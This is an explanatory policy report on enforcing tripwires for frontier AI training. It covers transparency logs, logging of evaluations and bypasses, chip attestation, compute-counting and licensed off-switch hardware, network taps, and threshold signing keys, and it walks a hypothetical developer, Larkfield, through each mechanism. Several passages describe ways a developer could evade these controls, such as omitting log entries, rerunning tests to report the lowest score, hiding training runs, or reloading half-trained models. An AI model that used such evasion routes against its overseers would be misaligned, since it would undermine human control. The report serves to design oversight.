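In September 2015, Google learned that an authority owned by Symantec, a security company, had prepared a certificate for google.com without permission. The evidence was in the public certificate logs, according to SecurityWeek. Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates. According to Sleevi's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015), Google's engineers then used only the logs to find, within minutes, several more that Symantec's investigation had missed. Symantec audited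 itself again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate from June 2016. In January 2017, a post on a public mailing list raised new concerns, and an investigation found that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set a timetable for ending all trust in Symantec's old infrastructure by October 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business. The logs had supplied evidence, but the penalty came from Google, which could cut Symantec off from its customers because it made a browser.

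### Who reads the log

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses that address for a service that millions of devices rely on to look up websites. Fina submitted the certificates to public logs, where anyone could have seen them, but the first public report Cloudflare lists is from September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate.

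Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the unauthorized certificates, because it runs certificate logs and offers its customers alerts about suspicious certificates. It admits to three failures in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Its alert system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, it lacked adequate filters for the huge number of legitimate certificates issued in its name, and it hadn't switched on alerts for all its own domains because they were so noisy. Staff also misjudged two direct warnings before noticing a message on a public mailing list, where Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, had described the certificates.

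Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had issued them for internal tests and had destroyed the keys, which Cloudflare couldn't verify. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, since most of the software that connects to this service doesn't require certificates to be in a log. Fina could have left them out, and there would have been no log entries to find.

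Someone has to read a log for it to serve as a warning, so an agreement on an AI tripwire should specify who reads each type of entry, by when, and what they must then do. Entries should have a fixed format so that software can pick out the few that matter, such as a change to a trip level in the middle of a training run. The auditor can also occasionally plant a harmless entry that looks suspicious to check whether anyone reports it.

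The deadline has to allow for publishing delays. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice the log's publishing delay before anyone can find it. If Larkfield's log could take a day to publish each entry, a two-hour bypass could be over long before the regulator could read about it.

### False entries and missing ones

A transparency log can show that nobody has altered an entry since it was added, but not that the entry was true or that every event was recorded. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder they built for the actions of AI agents. In their tests, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history. But they expressly don't promise a complete record, because the recorder protects only the events that reach it. They also warn that once an attacker controls the computer, any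 new entries may be false.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes that a permanent record of a model, an input and an output doesn't prove that the model produced the output. Signed statements from the hardware could help for some readings. Omissions are often harder to deal with, because an auditor can investigate a suspicious reading but may not know that one is missing.

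Sequence numbers are the easiest way to reveal missing entries. If the log jumps from entry 4,311 to entry 4,313, entry 4,312 is missing. This works only if someone assigns the numbers before the developer can decide what to leave out. If Larkfield numbers its entries when it submits them, it can omit an embarrassing test without leaving a gap. The cloud provider could instead number every job that Larkfield starts, so that Larkfield has to account for each one. A fixed timetable has much the same effect, because everyone knows when the next fortnightly evaluation is due.

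A stronger remedy is for other parties to refuse anything that isn't in the log. Chrome, for example, won't accept a certificate that a certificate authority has hidden from the logs. Similarly, a cloud provider could refuse to continue a training run unless the latest version of the model was in the log, and customers' software could refuse to load an unlogged model. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a prototype that checks the signed description of a software tool before an AI system may use it, and then logs the description. For a tripwire, the system should also wait for confirmation that the entry is in the log.

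This approach works only if an outsider controls a step the developer can't skip. A company that trains a model on its own computers and uses it only internally may never reach such a step.

Independent copies help with both false and missing entries. The cloud provider's billing records can contradict Larkfield's compute counts, and an outside tester can keep its own copy of the results. Copies also protect against data loss. Hashes can't restore a lost file, so Bindschaedler and colleagues call for storing the contents separately. Valsorda observes that losing the data behind an entry looks exactly like refusing to hand it over. Missing data should therefore count as a trip, as a missed heartbeat does.

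### What an AI developer should log

The log should cover anything that the developer might later want to rewrite, including its own decisions about the tripwire.

| Item | What the entry should contain | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Score, test version, hash of the model and name of the tester | Lowering a score after the fact |
| Model hashes | Hash of each saved version and of the version it came from | Testing one model and releasing another |
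| Threshold changes | Old level, new level, reason, approver and starting date | Backdating a looser level |
| Bypasses | Reason, approver, start and expiry | Leaving the tripwire off |
| Incident reports | What happened, when staff first noticed and when they understood it | Moving the date on which the company knew |

Larkfield should have to log each evaluation before it starts. If it logs only finished evaluations, it can run a test five times and record just the lowest score. With advance logging, the four unwanted runs would appear as entries without results. Larkfield should log a bypass in advance for the same reason, with an expiry time after which the tripwire switches back on.

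Model hashes link the entries to each other. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, provides no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described. A hash in the test entry lets anyone with access to the weights check whether they belong to the model that was tested. But hashes can't show how similar two models are. A minute of further training gives a model a completely new hash even if its behaviour has barely changed, so each entry should also name the previous version.

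The operator's signed receipt should cover the whole entry. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that a certificate log's timestamp covers only certain fields of the certificate and not the chain of certificates used to verify it, so nobody can hold the operator responsible for the chain. Similarly, if a receipt for a test score left out the version of the test, nobody could hold the operator responsible for the version recorded.

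### Keeping the contents confidential

Developers have good reasons not to publish all this, since an incident report may describe a security hole that is still open and hacking results may help attackers. Larkfield can instead log a hash of the entry, called a commitment, which fixes the contents without revealing them. Later it shows the entry to the auditor, who hashes it and checks that the result matches the log.

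A plain hash doesn't hide a short entry. There are only 101 whole-number scores from 0% to 100%, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. The solution is to attach a long random number to the score before hashing, and to reveal both to the auditor. Valsorda faced the same problem with email addresses, which are easy to guess, and used a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute.

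Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't work out the others. But whoever obtains the master key for a batch can read the whole batch. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifying chatbot transcripts, goes further and avoids a single public log because the conversations are private. Even a log of unreadable commitments reveals how many entries there are and when they arrived, so competitors could learn something from a sudden burst of incident reports.

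Confidentiality also makes the Fina problem worse. Strangers eventually spotted those certificates because anyone could read them. If only the monitor and the regulator can read Larkfield's entries, no one else can catch what they miss. A reasonable compromise is to publish threshold changes in full, disclose the existence of each bypass, and log only a commitment to the rest. The monitor and the regulator should receive the confidential contents automatically when Larkfield logs the commitment, so they don't have to know what to ask for.

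### Logs already in use for AI

The clearest use of these methods in AI so far is model signing. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models of any size and checks the signatures (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). Developers can use it with Sigstore, a signing service that records signing events in a public transparency log called Rekor, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF reports that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has also adopted the specification.

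A signature protects people who download a model from getting an altered copy. It doesn't show whether the model is dangerous or what tests it has passed, so a tripwire needs much more than a signature.

Research prototypes cover more of what a tripwire needs. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that logs training steps in a tree, publishes only the root, and keeps the raw logs private. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same kind of tree to the actions of AI agents on a computer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a log of an AI system's assessments of funding applications, along with evidence from the hardware about which model made them.

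Some of these designs don't protect against a dishonest operator. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a tool that issues receipts for an AI system's policy decisions, but states that the tool has no witnesses and no way for readers to compare what they have seen. A company could use it to keep its own staff honest, but outsiders would still have to trust the company.

Overhead is unlikely to be the obstacle. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built adds about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. It publishes its roots on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider the blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties can't agree in advance on whom to trust, and suggest that an ordinary transparency log may be cheaper and simpler otherwise.

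Larkfield, its monitor and the regulator can agree in advance, so an ordinary log will do. They appoint five witnesses, none of whom Larkfield owns or pays, and require four signatures. The operator would need three witnesses to collude with it to maintain a split view, but any two witnesses could stall the log by refusing to sign. If a stalled log counts as a missed heartbeat, those two could also halt training, so the agreement lets the parties replace any witness who gives no reason for refusing to sign. The cloud provider numbers every job and stops any run whose latest model hash is not in the log. Larkfield can still report a false compute count, though it can no longer revise a count after reporting it.

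## Using hardware to prove what the computers did

Larkfield still measures its own compute, but its training chips could provide a second measurement. Many processors can already sign a statement about the software they are running, which engineers call attestation. Researchers have also proposed chips that count their own operations, or that stop working unless someone renews their permission to run. Most of these designs shift some control from the developer to the chip maker. In December 2026, Congress was questioning the former head of Nvidia, the best-known chip maker, about chips that had allegedly ended up in China.

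### Attestation, step by step

Suppose the monitor wants to know whether a machine Larkfield rents is running an agreed program for counting training operations. The monitor acts as the verifier, the party that checks the chip's report.

1. At the factory, the chip maker stores a private key in the chip, where no software can read it, and adds the matching public key to a list. It also builds in a short program that always runs first. The key and the program are the root of trust, because every later step depends on them.
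2. When the machine starts, the built-in program hashes the next piece of software before running it, and that software does the same for the piece after it. The chip combines each hash into a running value. This is a measured boot.
3. The monitor sends a fresh challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the running value together with the challenge.
5. The monitor checks the signature against the chip maker's list, checks that the challenge is its own, and compares the running value with the one the approved software should produce.

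If three programs with hashes P, Q and S start in turn, the running value changes like this:

```
R1 = H(0, P)
R2 = H(R1, Q)
R3 = H(R2, S)
```

Software can add a hash to the running value but can't set the value directly, so a program that starts late can't erase the record of one that started earlier. The fresh challenge stops Larkfield from saving an accurate report on Monday and resending it on Tuesday while running different software.

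A measured boot records whatever software starts, good or bad. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also describes secure boot, in which the chip runs only firmware (its lowest-level software) that the manufacturer has signed.

A valid report proves only that someone with that chip's private key signed that running value after the monitor sent its challenge. If the key has never left the chip, the approved software started on that chip. The report doesn't prove that the counting program is correct, or that nobody took it over after it started. It also doesn't cover other machines, so Larkfield could run the approved program on a hundred chips and train on a thousand others. Petrie and Aarne point out that attested software makes records harder to falsify but can't stop a developer from running different software.

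The verifier needs more signatures to learn what a machine did after it started. In a system the company EQTY Lab was developing in 2025, the hardware's keys sign both a record of the starting software and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all the code and data the machine loads for training. An auditor with the full logs can check every signature, but the logs contain the developer's secrets. In April 2025, Nvidia's version of the underlying protection also covered only one server at a time, while frontier training uses thousands of chips.

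### Chips that count their own work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let a developer prove it had followed a rule without showing anyone its work. Petrie and Aarne's design has two main parts. A guarantee processor, a small component with a published design, reads what an AI chip is doing and signs a certificate if the work meets the rule. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. The system is flexible because the rules can change on chips already in use if enough of the named parties approve.

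In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor's part of the hardware on their way to the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for the processor is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. The card already sits on an important data path, and data center owners can fit one from another manufacturer, as Amazon does.

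The walls of the enclosure could contain a conductive mesh. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which a battery-powered sensor detects. If the aim is to check past work, an inspector only needs to find the damage later. But a developer might break in openly and carry on, so a guarantee about future work requires the enclosure to disable the chip before the developer reaches it, for example by discharging a capacitor into the chip.

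Petrie and Aarne work through one guarantee in detail, a count of all the operations used to make a model. Ordinary accounting is easy to cheat. A developer could claim that 80% of its data center serves customers and 20% trains models, while using the whole site for a single training run.

In their scheme, each chip first restarts to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor takes a new identity number and sets its count to zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed and how many operations each had performed. The receiving processor merges this with its own log, keeping the higher figure for each chip. With two chips, A and B, it works like this:

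| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000, but if the processors kept only a single running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to the 2,000 it had already counted and report 5,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

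The main loophole is that a developer could save a half-trained model, restart the count, and load the model back in from outside as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for the hash of any outside data, or having the system delay accepting large amounts of it. If the chips halt at 10²⁶ operations and the delay is three months, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ operations would need ten runs with nine delays between them, which would take more than two years.

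The count also leaves out work whose results a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts at generating training examples. It also assumes that the guarantee processor can measure how many operations its own chip has performed. The processor could read the chip's performance counters, but those are part of the chip it is supposed to be checking.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of tiny circuits, or security blocks, into each AI chip. Every block controls a small but essential job, such as routing data left or right, and does it only while it has an allowance:

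1. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

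The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. In the main design the chip contains only the authority's public key, so an attacker who scans it finds no secret to steal.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100 chip. Attackers would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas they can usually concentrate on a single weak point. Petrie mainly aims to prevent a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Stopping a nation state is a more ambitious goal.

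The authority's private key is a greater weakness than any single block. A thief could issue unlimited licences with it, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum of independent parties to control each key.

### A licence or a stop command

A simpler off-switch would let the chips run until they receive a command to stop. Petrie rejects this because nobody can reliably send a signal to chips that may be in an unknown place, behind shielding and off the internet. The two designs respond in opposite ways when someone does nothing:

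| What happens | With a stop command | With an expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer passes no messages to the chips | They keep running | They stop |
| The authority sends nothing | They keep running | They stop |
| The connection fails | They keep running | They stop |

Either the developer or the authority can therefore defeat a stop command by doing nothing. A licence works like a heartbeat signal in reverse, with an outsider sending regular messages to the developer's chips. To defeat it, someone has to forge a licence, steal the key, tamper with the chips or issue a licence they shouldn't.

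The drawback is that the authority can now halt training by doing nothing, whether out of malice or because its staff are on strike. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. Petrie and Aarne also consider guaranteeing a reduced level of performance that nobody could revoke. But if that fallback had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

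The length of the licence also limits how quickly the authority can respond. With a three-month licence, a developer could train for up to three months after the authority decided to stop it. If the chip counts processor cycles instead of reading a clock, a developer could leave the chip idle and save the unused cycles for later.

Automatic renewal would remove most of the benefit. If the authority's computer renews every licence unless an official steps in, that official can let a dangerous run continue by doing nothing. Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewal depend on auditors receiving evidence that the developer has followed the rules. Under that rule, Larkfield's chips would stop if its compute count didn't arrive.

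### Checking from outside the chip

Sensors and network taps can go into existing data centers, so they don't depend on features in the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, examines both.

A power sensor measures how much electricity the chips use, and the verifier compares this with what the declared jobs should need. If Larkfield hid a second training run among its declared work, the site would use more power than expected or the declared jobs would seem unusually slow. Baker and colleagues warn that such estimates are imprecise. If the estimate could be off by 5%, a developer with 100,000 chips might be able to hide the work of 5,000 of them.

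Power readings can't show whether a developer has described its jobs truthfully. To check, the verifier can re-run random pieces of the declared training on separate chips and see whether the results match. A developer might still be able to fake results it never computed, so Baker and colleagues call for further tests to catch this.

A network tap copies the data that passes between machines. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya designs a system of taps for rival governments. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes out of the building, while the developer keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the developer must feed the matching data to a sealed group of computers on site. These computers re-run the work and report whether it followed the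 rules. A developer that can't produce the data fails the check.

Random checks work well against a developer that wants to avoid being caught. If 1% of the records were false and re-running a false record always exposed it, 300 random checks would find at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same chip, because a manufacturer can hide sabotage so well that even an electron microscope would struggle to find it. Each side therefore brings its own computers to the sealed room, and a result leaves only if the computers agree. Both sides have to inspect only simple parts without software, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into two.

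The system still needs guards, cameras and inspections, since someone could otherwise run a cable around the tap. It also works better for monitoring responses to customers' requests than for monitoring training. Chips exchange far more data during training, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or copy very fast internal links. Both sides also need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, because it might come from a hardware fault.

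Cankaya wants the equipment to take only weeks or months to deploy and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built such a system yet, but some of the components are already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic.

### Custody, broken enclaves and old chips

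A developer with its own data center can take as long as it likes to open the machines. Petrie and Aarne concede that a nation state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they argue that cheating on a large scale means tampering with a large share of the chips without an inspector noticing. Baker and colleagues add that this takes staff, any of whom might report it. Petrie and Aarne think even limited security may be enough within one country, where a major effort to attack the system would be hard to hide. Larkfield rents its chips, so the cloud provider has custody of them, which helps as long as the provider is independent.

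Many attestation systems rely on secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside commercial processors and have a poor security record. In 2025, researchers with physical access broke several of these enclaves. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's technologies for secure enclaves and roots of trust. A stolen attestation key would be especially damaging because the thief could sign convincing reports about software that never ran. Baker and colleagues favour separate checking devices, whose designers can put security ahead of speed, though they admit that dedicated security hardware has failed too. A designer should treat attestation from a commercial chip as one source of evidence among several.

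The chip maker could defeat attestation. It usually supplies the list of genuine keys, so it could add a key that belongs to no real chip, and it could sign firmware that undercounts. Petrie and Aarne suggest that several parties observe the manufacturing and each publish a list of keys, so that outsiders can compare the lists. Inspectors could also check randomly chosen chips against the published design. Requiring a quorum to approve new firmware and recording each version in a transparency log would make a secret change harder still.

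Older chips lack most of these features. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all the leading designs. The previous generation would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years. In April 2025, they thought an outside project could fit the system to existing hardware within two to four years if integration proved easy. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s early, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Sensors, taps and the cloud provider's own records are more realistic for a tripwire that has to work soon.

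### The chip maker as a party

The chip-security rules Congress is discussing in late 2026 mostly concern where chips are, and a chip's location doesn't show what it computes. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require companies to track advanced chips through inspections, written assurances or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing. Foster also plans a bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which is much closer to Petrie's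 design.

In November the Chip Security Act was being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved attaching three chip-export bills to it. The main one would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders had not yet released the full package, and none of it was law.

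The congressional inquiry into Nvidia concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed bought nearly $12 billion worth between March 2024 and June 2025, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). An earlier letter, from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), put the purchases at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024. No charges were public as of December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

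Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, told House committees in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to a senior Democrat, by the end of the 11-hour interview Huang had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The committee's Republican majority said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had made. Nvidia says the government never formally warned it about Megaspeed, and that it voluntarily stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Investigators had asked for its sales records the month before.

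Nvidia also changed a measurement that outsiders relied on. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue, more than $23 billion, to customers billed in Singapore. The next year it sorted revenue by where customers had their headquarters, and Singapore no longer had its own line. Nvidia said this gave a better picture of its business, but the senators say it obscured the sales.

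None of this shows that Nvidia has ever falsified an attestation, but it does suggest that a chip maker may know little about where its chips go, and it has a financial reason not to look closely. Its employees can also become targets for spies. US officials suspect a Megaspeed executive of spying for China, and Huang has acknowledged a close personal relationship with that executive, but says he does not believe he ever shared sensitive information. A tripwire therefore shouldn't depend on the chip maker to volunteer damaging information about a customer, and no employee should be able to use the company's signing keys alone.

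Larkfield's monitor can start with what the cloud provider already has. The monitor sends the machines a fresh challenge every day, and their signed reports go to the monitor and the log at the same time. The provider separately sends readings from a power meter sealed by an outside inspector. If the compute count and the power readings differ by more than an agreed margin, that counts as a trip.

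Larkfield's current chips have no security blocks, so the provider cuts off Larkfield's access unless a signed approval arrives each day. Whoever signs the approval could stop the training for no good reason, or let it continue after a real trip.

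## Dividing the power to disable or reset the tripwire

The cloud provider cuts off Larkfield's access unless a signed approval arrives each day, so one signing key controls the whole training run. Several organisations can share that key so that none of them can use it alone. The mathematics of sharing a key is reliable and fairly simple, but finding keyholders who won't all fail at once is much harder.

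### Splitting a key

Ordinary locks are a poor way to divide this power. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution treats the secret as a number and gives each holder one point on a line or curve.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. A dealer picks a slope at random, in this case 3, and works out three points on the line 7 + 3*x*:

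| Holder (*x*) | 7 + 3*x* | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |

Any two points determine the line. Holders 1 and 2 subtract their shares to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then step back from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 get the same slope from 5 − 2, and two steps back from holder 2's share give 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so they halve their difference, 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, and again get a slope of 3.

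A single holder learns nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1, but one such line exists for each of the eleven possible secrets. The dealer was equally likely to have picked any of these lines, so a faster computer wouldn't help. To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, which three points determine. Real keys need a prime far larger than 11.

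The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret. The line 7 + 6*x* gives new shares of 2, 8 and 3. A thief who steals holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one will combine 10 with 8 and get 1 instead of 7. Shamir recommends changing the shares frequently so that a thief has to steal enough of them between one change and the next.

### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir imagined a company whose cheques need approval from three executives. A machine rebuilds the signing key from their three shares, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The whole key is briefly in that one machine, so anyone who has tampered with it can keep a copy.

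A threshold signature avoids this. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and only the parts leave the holders' computers. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies one such method. It builds on Schnorr signatures, whose main component is *r* + *c* × key, where *r* is a random number that the signer uses only once and *c* is a hash of the message and some public values.

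With the shares above, holders 1 and 2 could recover the key as 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. Instead of doing that sum, each of them puts one half of it into the signature. Suppose *c* is 4, and the holders pick random numbers 5 and 9:

```
Holder 1:   5 + 4 × (2 × 10) = 85  →  8
Holder 2:   9 + 4 × (−2)     =  1  →  1
Sum:                                  9

Check with the whole key:
(5 + 9) + 4 × 7 = 42  →  9
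```

In FROST, the holders exchange commitments to their random numbers, then each sends a part of the signature to a coordinator, who adds the parts up. The sum is the signature that the whole key would have produced, without anyone rebuilding the key. FROST also gives each holder a second random number, which protects against a known way of forging such signatures.

A single dealer who creates the shares knows the whole key, so the holders should generate it together, which Connolly and colleagues mention as the alternative. The finished signature looks as if one signer made it, so each holder should also record its approval in the transparency log, where outsiders can see who took part. The coordinator chooses the message, and the mathematics guarantees only that enough holders signed it, so holders still have to read it before signing.

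### Few to trip, more to reset

Tripping the tripwire should take fewer parties than resetting it. Larkfield loses some training time after a false trip, but a false reset may let a dangerous run continue, and the result may be impossible to undo.

Suppose five organisations hold keys, and each has a 2% chance per year of wrongly calling a trip. If one call is enough, the chance of a false trip in a given year is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). If two must agree, it falls to 0.38%, even if two wrong calls months apart count as agreement.

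Requiring two calls also makes it more likely that a real danger is missed. If each of the five holders has a 10% chance of failing to call when it should, all five stay silent once in 100,000 cases. With two calls required, the danger is missed if at least four stay silent, which happens about once in 2,200 cases. That is still rare, so two is a reasonable number for an immediate halt. One call should be enough to start the report and inspection in Larkfield's staged response, because those cost little.

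For resets, the danger is that enough corrupt holders sign together. A holder counts as corrupt if it has taken a bribe, given in to a threat or lost control of its key to a hacker. The next table assumes that each of the five holders has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The third column adds a 5% chance that a single cause corrupts all five. The last column assumes instead that the holders are honest but each has a 10% chance of being unavailable.

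| Signatures needed to reset | Chance that enough are corrupt, if independent | The same, with a 5% shared cause | Chance that a justified reset fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 44% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

In this case, requiring three of the five signatures is better than requiring four. Four would seem much safer if the holders were independent, but with a shared cause, the fourth signature reduces the risk only from 5.8% to 5.0% and makes a justified reset more than nine times as likely to fail.

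Requiring three signatures for a reset also prevents a deadlock. If a reset took four, any two holders could halt Larkfield's training and keep it halted for as long as they liked by refusing to sign. With a reset quorum of three, the other three can overrule them. In general, the trip quorum and the reset quorum shouldn't add up to more than the number of keyholders. The agreement should also stop the same two holders from halting the run again on the same evidence, or the two sides could keep halting and restarting it indefinitely.

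A bypass needs the same quorum as a reset, since it also lets training continue without protection. Otherwise Larkfield could ask for a bypass whenever it expected the holders to refuse a reset.

### How reactors vote

Nuclear engineers have worked on the same problem for decades, using sensors instead of keyholders. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US nuclear regulator, describes a system that shuts down a reactor when pressure or another measurement passes its limit. Four separate channels measure the pressure. High pressure triggers a shutdown when at least two channels read above 2,385 pounds per square inch, so one broken sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

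The votes go to two independent sets of logic circuits, each with its own breaker. Opening either breaker cuts the power that holds up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core. The channels must agree on the measurement, but either set of circuits can shut down the reactor alone. A channel that loses power also counts as a vote to trip, because the circuits treat a missing voltage as an alarm.

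Under the manual's maintenance rule, technicians switch a channel to "trip" before testing it, and an alarm sounds in the control room if they forget. During the test, one high reading from any of the other three channels is enough to shut the reactor down. Maintenance therefore makes the system more sensitive, whereas an ordinary bypass would make it less sensitive. An AI monitor that is down for repairs could likewise count as one vote to halt.

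Engineers need a bypass breaker to test the logic circuits in the older, relay-based design. The newer design sends test pulses too short to open the main breaker, so this test no longer needs a bypass. Designers who want fewer bypasses can look for similar tests that leave the protection running.

Each channel has its own wiring, cabinet and power supply, but shared causes still account for nearly all the remaining risk. Idaho National Laboratory's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System* analysed records from one manufacturer's US reactors between 1984 and 1998. It estimated that, without help from an operator, their protection systems would fail about seven times in a million. Common-cause failures contributed about 99% of that, so more channels of the same kind would hardly have helped. In three of the four design groups, an operator able to trip the reactor by hand reduced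 the risk by about three quarters, probably because people and relays can fail for different reasons. In the fourth, the reduction was only 13%.

Reactor parts mostly fail through wear, but an attacker who wants to reset an AI tripwire will deliberately look for a shared weakness, and identical software is an obvious place to start. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) warns that redundant digital systems may fail together if they run copies of the same program, follow the same design or share resources such as a network, and that such a fault can also set off a safety system when nothing is wrong. If one bug had a 1% chance per year of making all five of Larkfield's keyholders call a trip, the false-trip rate would rise from 0.38% to about 1.4%.

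### The key to the internet's root

The internet's address system has a master key that lets computers check whether a website's address record is genuine. A signature forged with it could mislead users worldwide. The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone breaks in, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the volunteers who help guard it.

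IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to the companies that run the system. Recovering the key that protects the backups requires five of seven shares, held by a similar group of outsiders. Recovery is the more drastic act and requires more people, and an AI tripwire should follow the same rule.

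The officers meet about four times a year to use the key. Staff stream the event, follow a published script and record every departure from it. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains that organisers try to have at least four officers present, in case one can't complete the task.

*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) gives the operator's account of two of these ceremonies that went wrong that year. In February, a failed lock kept the safe from opening. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days while the organisers worried that the officers would have to fly home. The ceremony took place four days late.

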